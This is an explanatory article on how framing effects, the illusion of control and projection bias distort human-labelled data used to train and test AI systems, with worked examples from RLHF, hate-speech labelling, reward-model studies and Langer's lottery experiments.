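# How framing effects, the illusion of control and projection bias distort human-labelled data for AI

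## What do human labels measure, and what are the three biases?

Human-labelled data are records of people's judgments that developers use to train and test AI systems. A label may be a category, a score, a choice between two outputs, a demonstration of a task, or an account of the person's own experience. A rater is anyone who labels, scores or compares items for the dataset. Developers mostly treat labels as measurements. For example, they take a ticked box as a measure of whether a post is hateful, and a click on the left-hand answer as a measure of which answer people want.

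However, people make systematic errors of judgment, including some that particularly affect labels. Their answers change with the wording of the question (a framing effect). They also tend to overestimate how much they influence outcomes (the illusion of control) and how closely their future wishes will resemble their present ones (projection bias). How much harm these biases do depends on what a label records and how the developer uses it.

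### The judgments that developers collect

The simplest label is a category. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) paid 917 raters to mark whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each rater read a tutorial with definitions and then labelled up to fifty tweets. A classifier trained on those labels predicts how a rater would label a new tweet.

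A score holds more information, but it means little unless you know what the ends of its scale stand for. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 raters score 150 chatbot requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They gave raters a question about today's weather in Seattle as the example of a 0 and a question about trafficking children across borders as the example of a 100, and told them to place everything else by their own values.

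The main type of human label for chatbots is the preference comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on training language models, that developers use comparisons mainly because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The label only records which answer the rater preferred, and sometimes both are wrong.

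A demonstration is less direct. When a person drives a car, for example, a learning system infers from the path which goals would make that driving sensible. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with simulated drivers. A driver who plans well ahead takes the same path whether they like high speed or low, so the system can't learn their preference from the path. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

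Finally, users report on their own experience, such as how much time an AI tool saved them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the research organisation METR compared such reports with logged times (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 programming tasks that 16 experienced developers had picked from their own projects. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but the times they had logged for each task were 19% longer with AI.

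The evidence for the slowdown is shaky. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the data with a method suited to small samples and gives an interval from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes no effect. A 20% saving is still far outside that interval. In a February update, METR (2026) judged that AI probably does speed developers up now, but so many developers were refusing to work without it that the new data could not show by how much. The trial is therefore poor evidence about current tools, but it is still rather good evidence that a report of time saved records an impression, which can be wrong even about whether AI saved time or added it.

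One kind of self-report also can't substitute for another. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) covers 2,898 engineers who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference comparisons to shape a chatbot's behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI began with a language model already trained to imitate answers written by about 40 contractors, then followed three steps.

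1. **Comparisons.** A rater sees between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranks them. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.
2. **Reward model.** The developers train a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. Training adjusts this model until the answers that raters preferred tend to get the higher numbers.
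3. **Fine-tuning.** The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In the third step, however, the reward comes from the reward model, not from raters. If it has learned the raters' mistakes along with their preferences, fine-tuning reinforces both. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure captures the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not human values in general.

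### The standard choice model

To get from choices to rewards, developers need an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is this:

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. The rewards r(A) and r(B) are how good each answer is by the rater's own standards. The logistic function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the rater picks the answer with the higher reward.

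Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. With β = 1, the rater picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. With β = 3 the probability is 0.95, and with β = 0 it is 0.5 whatever the rewards are. Training uses the same formula to infer rewards from raters' choices. With β = 1, if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73, and the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the penalty.

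In Kaufmann and colleagues' explanation of the formula, each option has a fixed value, the person perceives that value with a random disturbance added, and they choose whichever option looks better at that moment. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the logistic formula. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so β cannot be estimated from choices alone. Estimating it requires a calibration case where the rewards are already known, and in practice many developers, including Ouyang and colleagues, leave it at 1.

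The disturbance matters most for the three biases. In this model, it is the only source of rater error, and it favours neither option.

### Random and systematic error

A rater who misclicks or is tired makes a random error, which varies independently from one judgment to the next and shrinks when developers average many judgments. If the instructions lead most raters to take "harm" to mean physical injury, the error is systematic. It shifts many labels in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it.

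Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* gives mean squared error as bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error and noise is the scatter around that average. If a task took 60 minutes and one group recalls 50 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the group's mean squared error is 100 + 100 = 200. A second group that averages 60 minutes, with a standard deviation of 14, has a mean squared error of 0 + 196 = 196. The two errors are almost equal, but averaging thousands of reports would still give an estimate about 10 minutes too low for the first group, while the second group's estimate would be close to 60.

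Agreement between raters is a common check on label quality, but it catches only random error. Ouyang and colleagues' training raters agreed 72.6% of the time. Under the standard choice model, if every pair of answers were equally hard, that rate would mean each rater picks the better answer about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). This is reassuring if the raters' errors are independent. But raters misled by the same wording will tend to make the same mistake, which raises the agreement rate.

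Even the random part of the error is often unknown, because measuring it takes several labels for the same item, and *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* notes that most benchmarks in its field do not release them. The harm also depends on how the labels are used. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), items with no stable best answer may be tolerable in training data but make poor test items, because a benchmark scores every model against each label as if it were true.

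### Labels with and without a right answer

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, compare labelling to answering a survey and borrow survey research's distinction between factual and opinion questions. "Is there a bicycle in this photo?" is a factual question, so someone can check the answer. "Which of these responses is most helpful?" asks for an opinion. Time saved is a factual matter because it can be measured with a clock, though hardly anyone does this. Hate speech and harm scores are closer to opinion. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, gives a clear example of an opinion question by asking which of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish is better.

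With factual labels, error is the distance from the truth. With opinion labels, two raters can disagree without either being wrong. Li and colleagues found that raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, and that more educated raters gave lower ones. Rater traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, against 27% for features of the requests, but the pattern was regular, and Li and colleagues treat it as information about people's values. It is still possible to catch a systematic error in opinion labels without knowing the right answer. If comparable groups of raters judge the same item under two equivalent descriptions and give different answers, the description has done some of the work. (Whether a settled preference lies underneath is a matter of dispute.)

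This distinction also helps to explain why human judgments still matter in 2026. Developers can often do without raters when a program can check the answer. For example, a program can pair a correct solution to a maths problem with a wrong one, or check whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, as the prompt required. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons. Lambert says the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, but reports that professional workforces still produce datasets for the most popular ones.

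The labelling still left to people probably involves mostly taste and expertise. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024) gives the example of medical images, which medical professionals need to label. People also need to read automatic labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a manual review of suspect items, in which the most common fault was an answer marked correct because it satisfied the rule used to build the item. In many of these cases, the rejected answer served the request better.

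If anything, self-reports have become more important, because companies use them to judge how much AI is speeding up AI research. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, run from February to April 2026, the median self-reported speed-up was threefold. METR warned that such answers may be too high and noted that Anthropic's system cards (the documents that accompany its models) draw on similar but smaller staff surveys. So automation may well reduce the number of human labels but leave people to answer the questions on which they are most easily swayed. Eckman and colleagues say that context is especially likely to influence answers to opinion questions, because respondents often form the opinion only when asked.

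### Where each bias enters

Many labels require the rater to look past the item to its consequences. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", and dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would eventually use the answer. A judgment of that kind has several parts, which a formula can separate:

value of A = sum over outcomes s of P(s given A) × u(s)

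The rater has to understand what A is and what the question asks, estimate the probability P of each outcome if A goes ahead, and forecast u, how much they or someone else will want that outcome when it happens. Each bias mainly affects a different one of these tasks.

Framing changes how a rater understands the question. Asking whether a chatbot should be allowed to give an answer is logically the same as asking whether it should be forbidden to give it, but the two wordings make the rater think of different considerations. Eckman and colleagues use a four-step account of answering (comprehension, retrieval, integration, mapping onto the answer choices), in which wording affects the first step and, through it, the rest. Labelling studies provide direct evidence of a closely related effect. Kern and colleagues kept the tweets and definitions constant and changed only how the screens divided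 and ordered the task, and the share of hate-speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%.

The illusion of control distorts P, the belief about what actions cause. For example, a driver might demonstrate a merge into a narrow gap, sure that skilful steering will decide the outcome, when it mostly depends on whether the car behind brakes. A system that treats the merge as a well-informed choice will infer that the driver does not much mind a collision. Chan and colleagues model the bias by simulating people with ordinary wishes but distorted beliefs about how predictably their actions lead to results. Their simulations show how the error could enter the data, but not how often real raters make it.

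Projection bias acts on u. In a hypothetical example, a rater with a free afternoon and plenty of energy compares two three-month exercise plans written by a chatbot and picks the demanding one. On a wet evening in week five, the same person would have picked the modest one, but the dataset contains only the first choice, labelled as what this person wants. The evidence for projection bias in AI data comes largely from general psychology and formal models, with little direct testing on raters.

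## How much does wording change the labels people give?

Of the three biases, framing is the easiest to test on raters, because an experimenter can keep the item constant and change only its description. In the classic test, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read about lives saved. Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

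A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Yet 72% of the students who read about lives saved chose the certain option, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Either choice is defensible, since every programme saves 200 people on average, but a preference that depends on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or deaths is much harder to defend.

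They explain the reversal by saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives saved is its square root. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5 ÷ 3, or about 8.2, so people prefer the certain option. Deaths count as losses, so their values are negative. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth about −16.3, so people prefer the gamble. The full account, prospect theory, also gives losses more weight than gains and adjusts the probabilities, but the diminishing effect of each extra life is enough to produce the reversal.

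Another result in the same article is closer to the way a labelling task splits up a judgment. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, first between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and then between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one.

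This is an unusually clear framing error because most of these people picked a pair that was worse regardless of how much risk they wanted to take.

### Equivalent wordings and changes of emphasis

Psychologists often sort framing effects into three types, following a scheme by Irwin Levin and colleagues. Risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, describes a sure thing and a gamble in terms of either gains or losses. Attribute framing describes a single feature positively or negatively. Minced beef tends to get better ratings as "75% lean" than as "25% fat", and a labelling task might similarly describe a chatbot's proof as having "nine of ten steps correct" or "one of ten steps wrong". Goal framing stresses either the benefit of doing something or the harm of not doing it. A developer could tell raters that careful work keeps abusive posts off a platform, or that careless work lets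 them through, and the warning might make raters quicker to flag borderline posts.

Attribute framing is probably the most relevant to labelling, since raters rarely choose between explicit gambles. (A comparison between a cautious answer and one that is either excellent or badly wrong comes fairly close, though.)

In all three types, the two descriptions are meant to imply each other. Many changes of wording that people call framing lack this property. If one form asks whether a chatbot's answer about chest pain is informative and another asks whether it is safe, the questions are about different aspects of the answer, so a rater can consistently say yes to one and no to the other. Telling raters who wrote a text adds a fact without changing the text or the question. Most labelling experiments are of these looser kinds, so a difference between two groups of labels doesn't necessarily mean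 that anyone made a mistake.

### What raters can infer from the wording

Two logically equivalent descriptions can give people different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this information leakage. People who watched a full glass drain to halfway are more likely to call it half empty than people who watched an empty one fill to halfway, so a listener who hears "half empty" can sensibly guess that the glass used to be fuller. Similarly, a doctor who describes a treatment by its survival rate may be implicitly recommending it, and it isn't irrational for a patient to pick up on this.

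David Mandel, also a psychologist, has a different objection about how people read numbers. In everyday English, a promise to save 200 people can mean at least 200. On that reading, the other version of the disease problem means that at least 400 people will die, so the two certain programmes are no longer the same, because the first allows for more survivors and the second for more deaths. Mandel found that the framing effect disappeared when the text said "exactly 200" and "exactly 400".

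The ambiguity Mandel pointed to probably explains only part of the effect. Tversky and Kahneman had already told students to treat the figures as exact scientific estimates, and Valerie Reyna and colleagues have since reported framing effects that persisted after attempts to remove the ambiguity. Mandel's objection also does little to explain the paired gambles, where people saw the same kind of dollar amounts either separately or added up.

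Raters can reason sensibly and still produce poor data. Suppose a form asks "Is this post harmful?" and the rater takes the question as a hint that someone has already reported the post. That is a fair guess, and it may well be a good reason to lean towards yes. But the developer wanted an independent opinion, and the label partly reflects the suspicion implied by the developer's own question.

A workable rule is to count a shift in a label as an error when the label changes with something the developer does not want it to measure, even if the rater acted reasonably. The same dataset can therefore be accurate for one use and wrong for another, as in several of the labelling experiments.

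### The same tweets on different screens

Kern and colleagues tested changes to the layout of the labelling screen, which are about the smallest changes a developer could make. They drew 3,000 tweets from an older dataset, deliberately including many that its raters had disagreed on, and randomly assigned each new rater to one of five layouts. They collected three labels per tweet under each layout, then trained a separate set of classifiers on each layout's labels.

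| Layout | Hate-speech labels | Offensive-language labels | Model accuracy, hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 68.1% | 80.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
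| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 69.6% | 79.4% |

Each accuracy figure is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it, so guessing would score 50%. Kern and colleagues measured them against test labels pooled from all five layouts.

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, although raters could tick both boxes. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Some raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the categories side by side may have made raters think harder about the difference between them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Kern and colleagues say they should have included a sixth layout with the order of the options reversed. When raters went through all the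 tweets twice, both categories got fewer labels on the second pass, perhaps partly because of fatigue.

The difference of 6.7 percentage points between layouts is larger than the margin of error a developer would normally report. With roughly 9,000 labels per layout, a simple 95% margin of error around a share of 30% is about one point either way, though the real margin is wider because each rater supplied up to 50 of those labels. Question order alone produced a similar gap in an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe. Raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

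The effect on the trained models was smaller. Kern and colleagues used BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt into classifiers, and averaged ten training runs per layout. Accuracy varied by two or three points. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, which suggests that the layouts did not train them to classify hate speech in distinct ways.

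The majority hate-speech labels from any two layouts agreed at a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The predictions of models trained on those layouts agreed at 0.75 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement between layouts was therefore probably random variation from having just three raters per tweet, which training smooths out. For offensive language, though, layout had a systematic effect on the models. Models trained on the four split layouts agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the single-screen model at only 0.68 to 0.75.

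Kern and colleagues leave open whether the differences are errors. If each tweet has one true label, the layout adds noise, but if the labels from every layout are equally valid, changing the screen changed the meaning of the category. Noise seems the better description here, because nothing relevant to hate speech varied between the groups. The definitions were the same, and splitting a form in two gives a rater no information about a tweet. Some of the labels must therefore be wrong for the developer's purpose, though nobody can say which layout produced the most accurate ones.

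### Asking about a fact or about a rule

A larger change is to ask a different question and assume the answer will be the same. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes of conduct: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in the meal policy.

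Raters recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk then saw a photo or a short text. In the factual version, they said whether each of the three features was present and were not told about any rule. An item counted as a violation if a rater ticked at least one feature. In the rule version, raters read the code and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 raters judged each item in each version.

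People found fewer violations when asked whether an item broke the code than when asked whether it had the features the code prohibits. Logically, the two versions should give the same labels, since an item breaks the code exactly when it has one of those features. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Labels changed most for borderline items. Among meals on which at least 20% of the factual labels disagreed, 63% got significantly different labels in the two versions.

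The results for individual forum comments are much weaker. Only 3.5% of comments had significantly different labels, and a test with a 5% threshold can flag about that many by chance. So the evidence for a gap is strong for meals and dogs, but for comments it comes mostly from the small average difference.

Differences in context aren't enough to explain the gap between the factual labels and those from people who read the rule. "High skin exposure" could mean one thing for a night out and another for an office, so Balagopalan and colleagues added a third version that asked about features but also gave the setting, such as whether the clothes would suit an office or school. The labels still differed significantly from those in the rule version. For meals and dogs, mentioning the setting made no significant difference to the factual labels. However, a sentence about an office gives people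 much less information than a written code with consequences for the person in the photo.

Part of the gap may arise because raters who check three features have three chances to mark a violation by mistake, while those who answer a single question about the rule have only one. If a rater wrongly ticks each feature 5% of the time and the mistakes are independent, 14% of acceptable items will count as violations, because any one tick is enough (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14). Balagopalan and colleagues do report that raters marked 11 of the 12 features less often in the rule version. However, these raters had already given a verdict and were choosing features to justify it, so anyone who had just said "no violation" had a reason to leave the boxes empty. The comparison suggests that people are more reluctant to find a fault when it counts against someone, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation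 that more questions produce more mistakes.

Either way, models trained on the factual labels found more violations than human judges did in all four settings. Using these labels reduced accuracy at least as much as problems that usually get more attention, such as noisy labels or a smaller dataset. Balagopalan and colleagues give examples of systems for construction-site dress codes, toxic comments and online exams that use factual labels in place of judgments about whether a rule was broken. They strongly suspect that this is standard practice, though few developers disclose how they collected their labels.

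"Does this meal contain a lot of sugar?" and "Does this meal break the school's policy?" are different questions, and a rater may reasonably require more sugar before answering yes to the second, so it would be odd to call the difference in labels a bias in the raters. The factual labels are fine as a record of what people see in the pictures, but a developer who converts them into verdicts about the policy will find too many violations, to the disadvantage of whoever packed the lunch.

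### Telling raters about the writer

Extra information can also improve a label. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find insulting are ordinary or friendly. Classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label these tweets, and tweets by self-identified African Americans, as offensive compared with other tweets. The researchers proposed telling raters a tweet's dialect or its writer's likely race. Raters who were made explicitly aware of the dialect were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive.

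A speaker's dialect is part of what the words mean, so a rater who doesn't recognise it is missing a fact that the writer's intended readers have. Describing the dialect therefore differs from the forum form that hints at a reported post, although here too the tweet's text stays the same and the label changes because of something the researcher said. If the label should record whether the tweet is offensive in its own setting, then labels given without the description contain the error, and the description removes some of it.

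If a company wants to know how strangers will react to a post, it makes sense to measure the reactions of raters who haven't been told the writer's race or dialect, though this doesn't settle whether the company should delete the post. Raters who have been told may also become more careful for reasons that have little to do with meaning, such as not wanting to look prejudiced, so a drop in offensive labels could reflect either better understanding or greater caution. Labels from people who speak the dialect would help to tell these apart. Better understanding would be the more likely explanation if informed outsiders moved towards the speakers' judgments on individual tweets, accepting the friendly ones and still flagging the real insults, but not if they just flagged less of everything.

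### Descriptions of a claim or a system

Mistakes are easier to define for factual claims. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, built a dataset called FrameRef from claims that people had already checked against Wikipedia. A language model rewrote each claim in five styles, which appealed to authority, consensus, emotion, sensation or prestige. Another model checked that the main assertion had not changed. In rewriting "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas", for example, the first model described the fact as "widely acknowledged" or Vaughan as a "legendary blues guitarist".

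The human test used 40 claims, half of them true, each in its original wording and in all five styles. Each of 120 raters judged 20 items without looking anything up and never saw the same claim twice. Raters accepted 70% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones. The acceptance rate varied with style for false claims (p = 0.038) but not reliably for true ones (p = 0.23).

This is rather thin evidence that framing works mainly on false claims. One p-value is below 0.05 and the other is above it, but showing that the two effects differ would take a direct comparison. The chi-square test used here also treats all judgments as independent, although each rater made 20 of them and all the judgments of false claims concerned the same 20 statements. Correcting for this could easily raise the p-value of 0.038 above 0.05.

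The results by familiarity are equally tentative. Framing had no visible effect on raters who knew little about a topic. Those who said they knew it well were more confident and worse at rejecting false claims. They accepted false claims more often than chance in the emotional and prestige styles, but also in the original wording, so the style can't fully explain their errors. When false claims were attributed to an authority, their acceptance was not reliably above chance.

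Two of the styles add something that a sensible person might treat as evidence. For one, the model had instructions to attribute the claim to a credible but unnamed expert, and for the other, to assert broad agreement. De Lima and colleagues treat these as surface changes to the claim, but real agreement among experts would be a good reason to believe it. A rater who trusts the phrase "widely acknowledged" may be following a rule that works most of the time, but the label is still wrong if the claim is false. A fact-checking model trained on such labels could learn to treat the phrase as a sign that a claim is true.

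The way an AI system is described can also change how people judge it, including on tasks with no answer key. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) gave 42 students a practice job interview. Days later, the students saw what they believed was an AI system's assessment of how concise and how anxious their answers had been. Trained researchers had actually scored the answers by hand, in the same way for everyone.

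Only the description of the system varied. Half the students read that the system was a basic model a graduate student had built from 150 interview transcripts. The others read that it was an advanced neural network from Meta AI, trained on 63 million news articles and refined on interviews. Everyone had to pass a short quiz on the description before continuing.

The students also rated their own answers, some of them both before and after seeing the system's scores. Those with the "advanced" system gave ratings closer to the system's (p = 0.007) and moved further towards it from their earlier ratings (p = 0.004). They agreed more with its written advice (p = 0.031) and were more willing to apply it (p = 0.044). The differences in trust (p = 0.269) and in willingness to use the system again (p = 0.061) were not significant. A strict correction for six comparisons would lower the threshold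 from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only the two results on the students' own ratings would remain significant. These are arguably the most important results for labelling, because they show people changing their judgment of their own work as well as their opinion of a product.

The participants' ratings were understandable, since a system from a large laboratory usually is better than one student's project and they had no reason to suspect a trick. But the labels are wrong as a measure of the advice's quality, because the same procedure produced the advice in both groups. If a company wanted to predict how customers will respond to the product with its name attached, the effect of the name would belong in the measurement. Telling raters that one of two answers comes from the newest model may cause a similar shift, although Chu and colleagues tested neither comparisons between answers nor anyone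 outside computer science courses.

### Instructions for preference comparisons

None of these experiments involves preference comparisons between chatbot answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lists framing among the biases that can distort such comparisons. In their own experiments, Horter and colleagues simulated the biased choices by taking questions with a sound answer and a biased one and, by default, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. For the claim about real people, they cite *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026), among other work.

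D'Alonzo and colleagues critically read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017, so their evidence can't show how much a given wording changes raters' labels. They argue that RLHF is partly a survey, because it collects and combines opinions, and partly content moderation, because it decides what a chatbot may say. They find that current practice falls short of the standards of survey research on basic points, such as whether the questions measure what they should and which population the raters represent.

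They point out that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, and then filter out or merge many of the disagreements that remain. If the shared instruction sheet leads every rater to treat a refusal as the safe choice, the dataset won't reveal the effect, because no comparable group had a different sheet. Kern and colleagues could find the effect of layout only because they ran five versions.

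A company may decide what "helpful" means in its own product, so the influence of its instructions on labels isn't an error if it wants a chatbot that follows those instructions and describes the data that way. But if it presents the labels as what people prefer, the instructions have made them less accurate for their stated purpose. According to D'Alonzo and colleagues, developers don't disclose enough about RLHF for outsiders to evaluate whose views a deployed system reflects.

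### Would asking for the worse answer give a different model?

Developers usually ask raters to pick the better answer, and they rarely vary that wording. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, suggest that this may leave reward models too insensitive to differences between bad answers, which is a problem if the models are partly meant to steer chatbots away from harm.

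When raters choose between two answers, "Which is better?" and "Which is worse?" are logically equivalent, and the standard choice model doesn't distinguish between them. The wording can matter only if raters look at different things when they answer each question. Christian and colleagues cite research on people choosing between two holidays, one with many attractions and many drawbacks and the other with few of either. People tend to pick the first holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel.

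The wording of the question could reverse a label even if the raters and answers stay the same. Suppose a detailed answer has 6 points of strengths and 6 of faults, and a bland one has 3 of each. Suppose also that raters count strengths in full and faults at half when asked which answer is better. The detailed answer then scores 6 − 3 = 3 and the bland one 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the label favours the detailed answer. When asked which answer is worse, the raters count faults in full and strengths at half. The detailed answer then scores 3 − 6 = −3 and the bland one 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, so raters pick the detailed answer as worse and the label favours the bland one. A reward model trained on these labels would learn opposite preferences depending on which question the raters were asked.

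However, Christian and colleagues tested reward models, not raters. They had ten openly available reward models score every token (a word, word fragment or symbol) in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 replies, depending on its vocabulary. They then compared the scores with published lists that rate how positive or negative words are. Eight of the models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. With "best" in place of "greatest", nine did. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, five distinguished more sharply among negative words.

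The models' scores depend on how a prompt is framed, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the question put to the raters. Christian and colleagues had no reward models trained on "worse" judgments to compare with these ten, so the cause could be something else. Most tokens are scraps of words or computer code, and almost any scoring system would group those together at the bottom and spread out the few sensible replies at the top. By comparing the rankings, Christian and colleagues also found that reward models inherit tendencies from the language models that developers build them on. They propose only that current practice "may" be undermining its own aim.

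If raters gave inconsistent answers to the two questions, at least some of the labels would be wrong as measures of overall quality, since an answer can't be both better and worse than another. Sher and McKenzie's objection would still apply to the raters. A rater asked "Which is worse?" could sensibly conclude that the developer cares most about faults, and give them more weight. The developer might even want that in a dataset meant to teach a chatbot to avoid harm.

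The missing experiment is simple. A developer could show the same pairs of answers to two randomly assigned groups of raters, ask one group for the better answer and the other for the worse, and train a reward model on each set of labels. The developer could then compare how well each model separates mildly poor answers from dangerous ones. Training the models might be unnecessary. If the two groups' choices implied the same preferences, apart from random error, the training data would be the same, and something other than the wording would have to explain the coarse scores.

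## When do people overestimate their own influence, and how does this affect what they report?

A rater can understand a question and still answer it poorly because they are wrong about what caused the thing they are judging. For example, they may take credit for an outcome that would have happened anyway. The psychologist Ellen Langer named this mistake the illusion of control in 1975. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) quotes her definition of it as an expected chance of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant".

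Taken literally, this definition also covers plain optimism, because it doesn't mention anything the person does. Langer argued more narrowly that people overrate their chances because they feel that their own behaviour affects the outcome, even when it can't. They therefore overestimate how much more likely they are to succeed if they act in a certain way than if they don't.

Suppose half of a chatbot's jokes are funny, however the user words the request. A user who believes careful wording raises the share to 80% has an illusion of control. A user who expects 80% of the jokes to be funny whatever anyone types is too optimistic. A user who is sure they can tell which jokes other people will laugh at, but is often wrong, is overconfident. A user who knows the wording makes no difference, but praises their own prompts because the researcher seems to hope for it, is trying to please. All four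 might give the same answer to the question "How well did your prompts work?"

### Langer's lottery tickets

In the best known of her six experiments, Langer sold office workers $1 lottery tickets in the form of cards with pictures of football players. She let 27 people pick their own card and gave the other 26 a card that matched one from the first group. Just before the draw, she offered to buy the tickets back and asked each person to name a price. Those who had picked their card asked for an average of $8.67, compared with $1.96 for the others.

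In another experiment, people did not choose their lottery numbers. Some learned their three numbers over successive days, while others learned them all at once. On the day of the draw, Langer offered to swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Those who had learned their numbers gradually were more confident of winning, and 64% of them kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Langer concluded that people confuse chance with skill when a situation has features that usually go with skill, namely choice, involvement, competition and familiarity.

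People can ask a high price for a ticket without overestimating its odds, though. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that people may have liked the player on their card, or dreaded selling a ticket that went on to win. They therefore ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, most of which asked people how likely they were to win or let them bet on the outcome. In one, people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. The averages were 5.49 and 5.45. In another, people could bet up to 50 cents on a number, and both groups bet an average of 21 cents. Hiding the true odds made no difference either.

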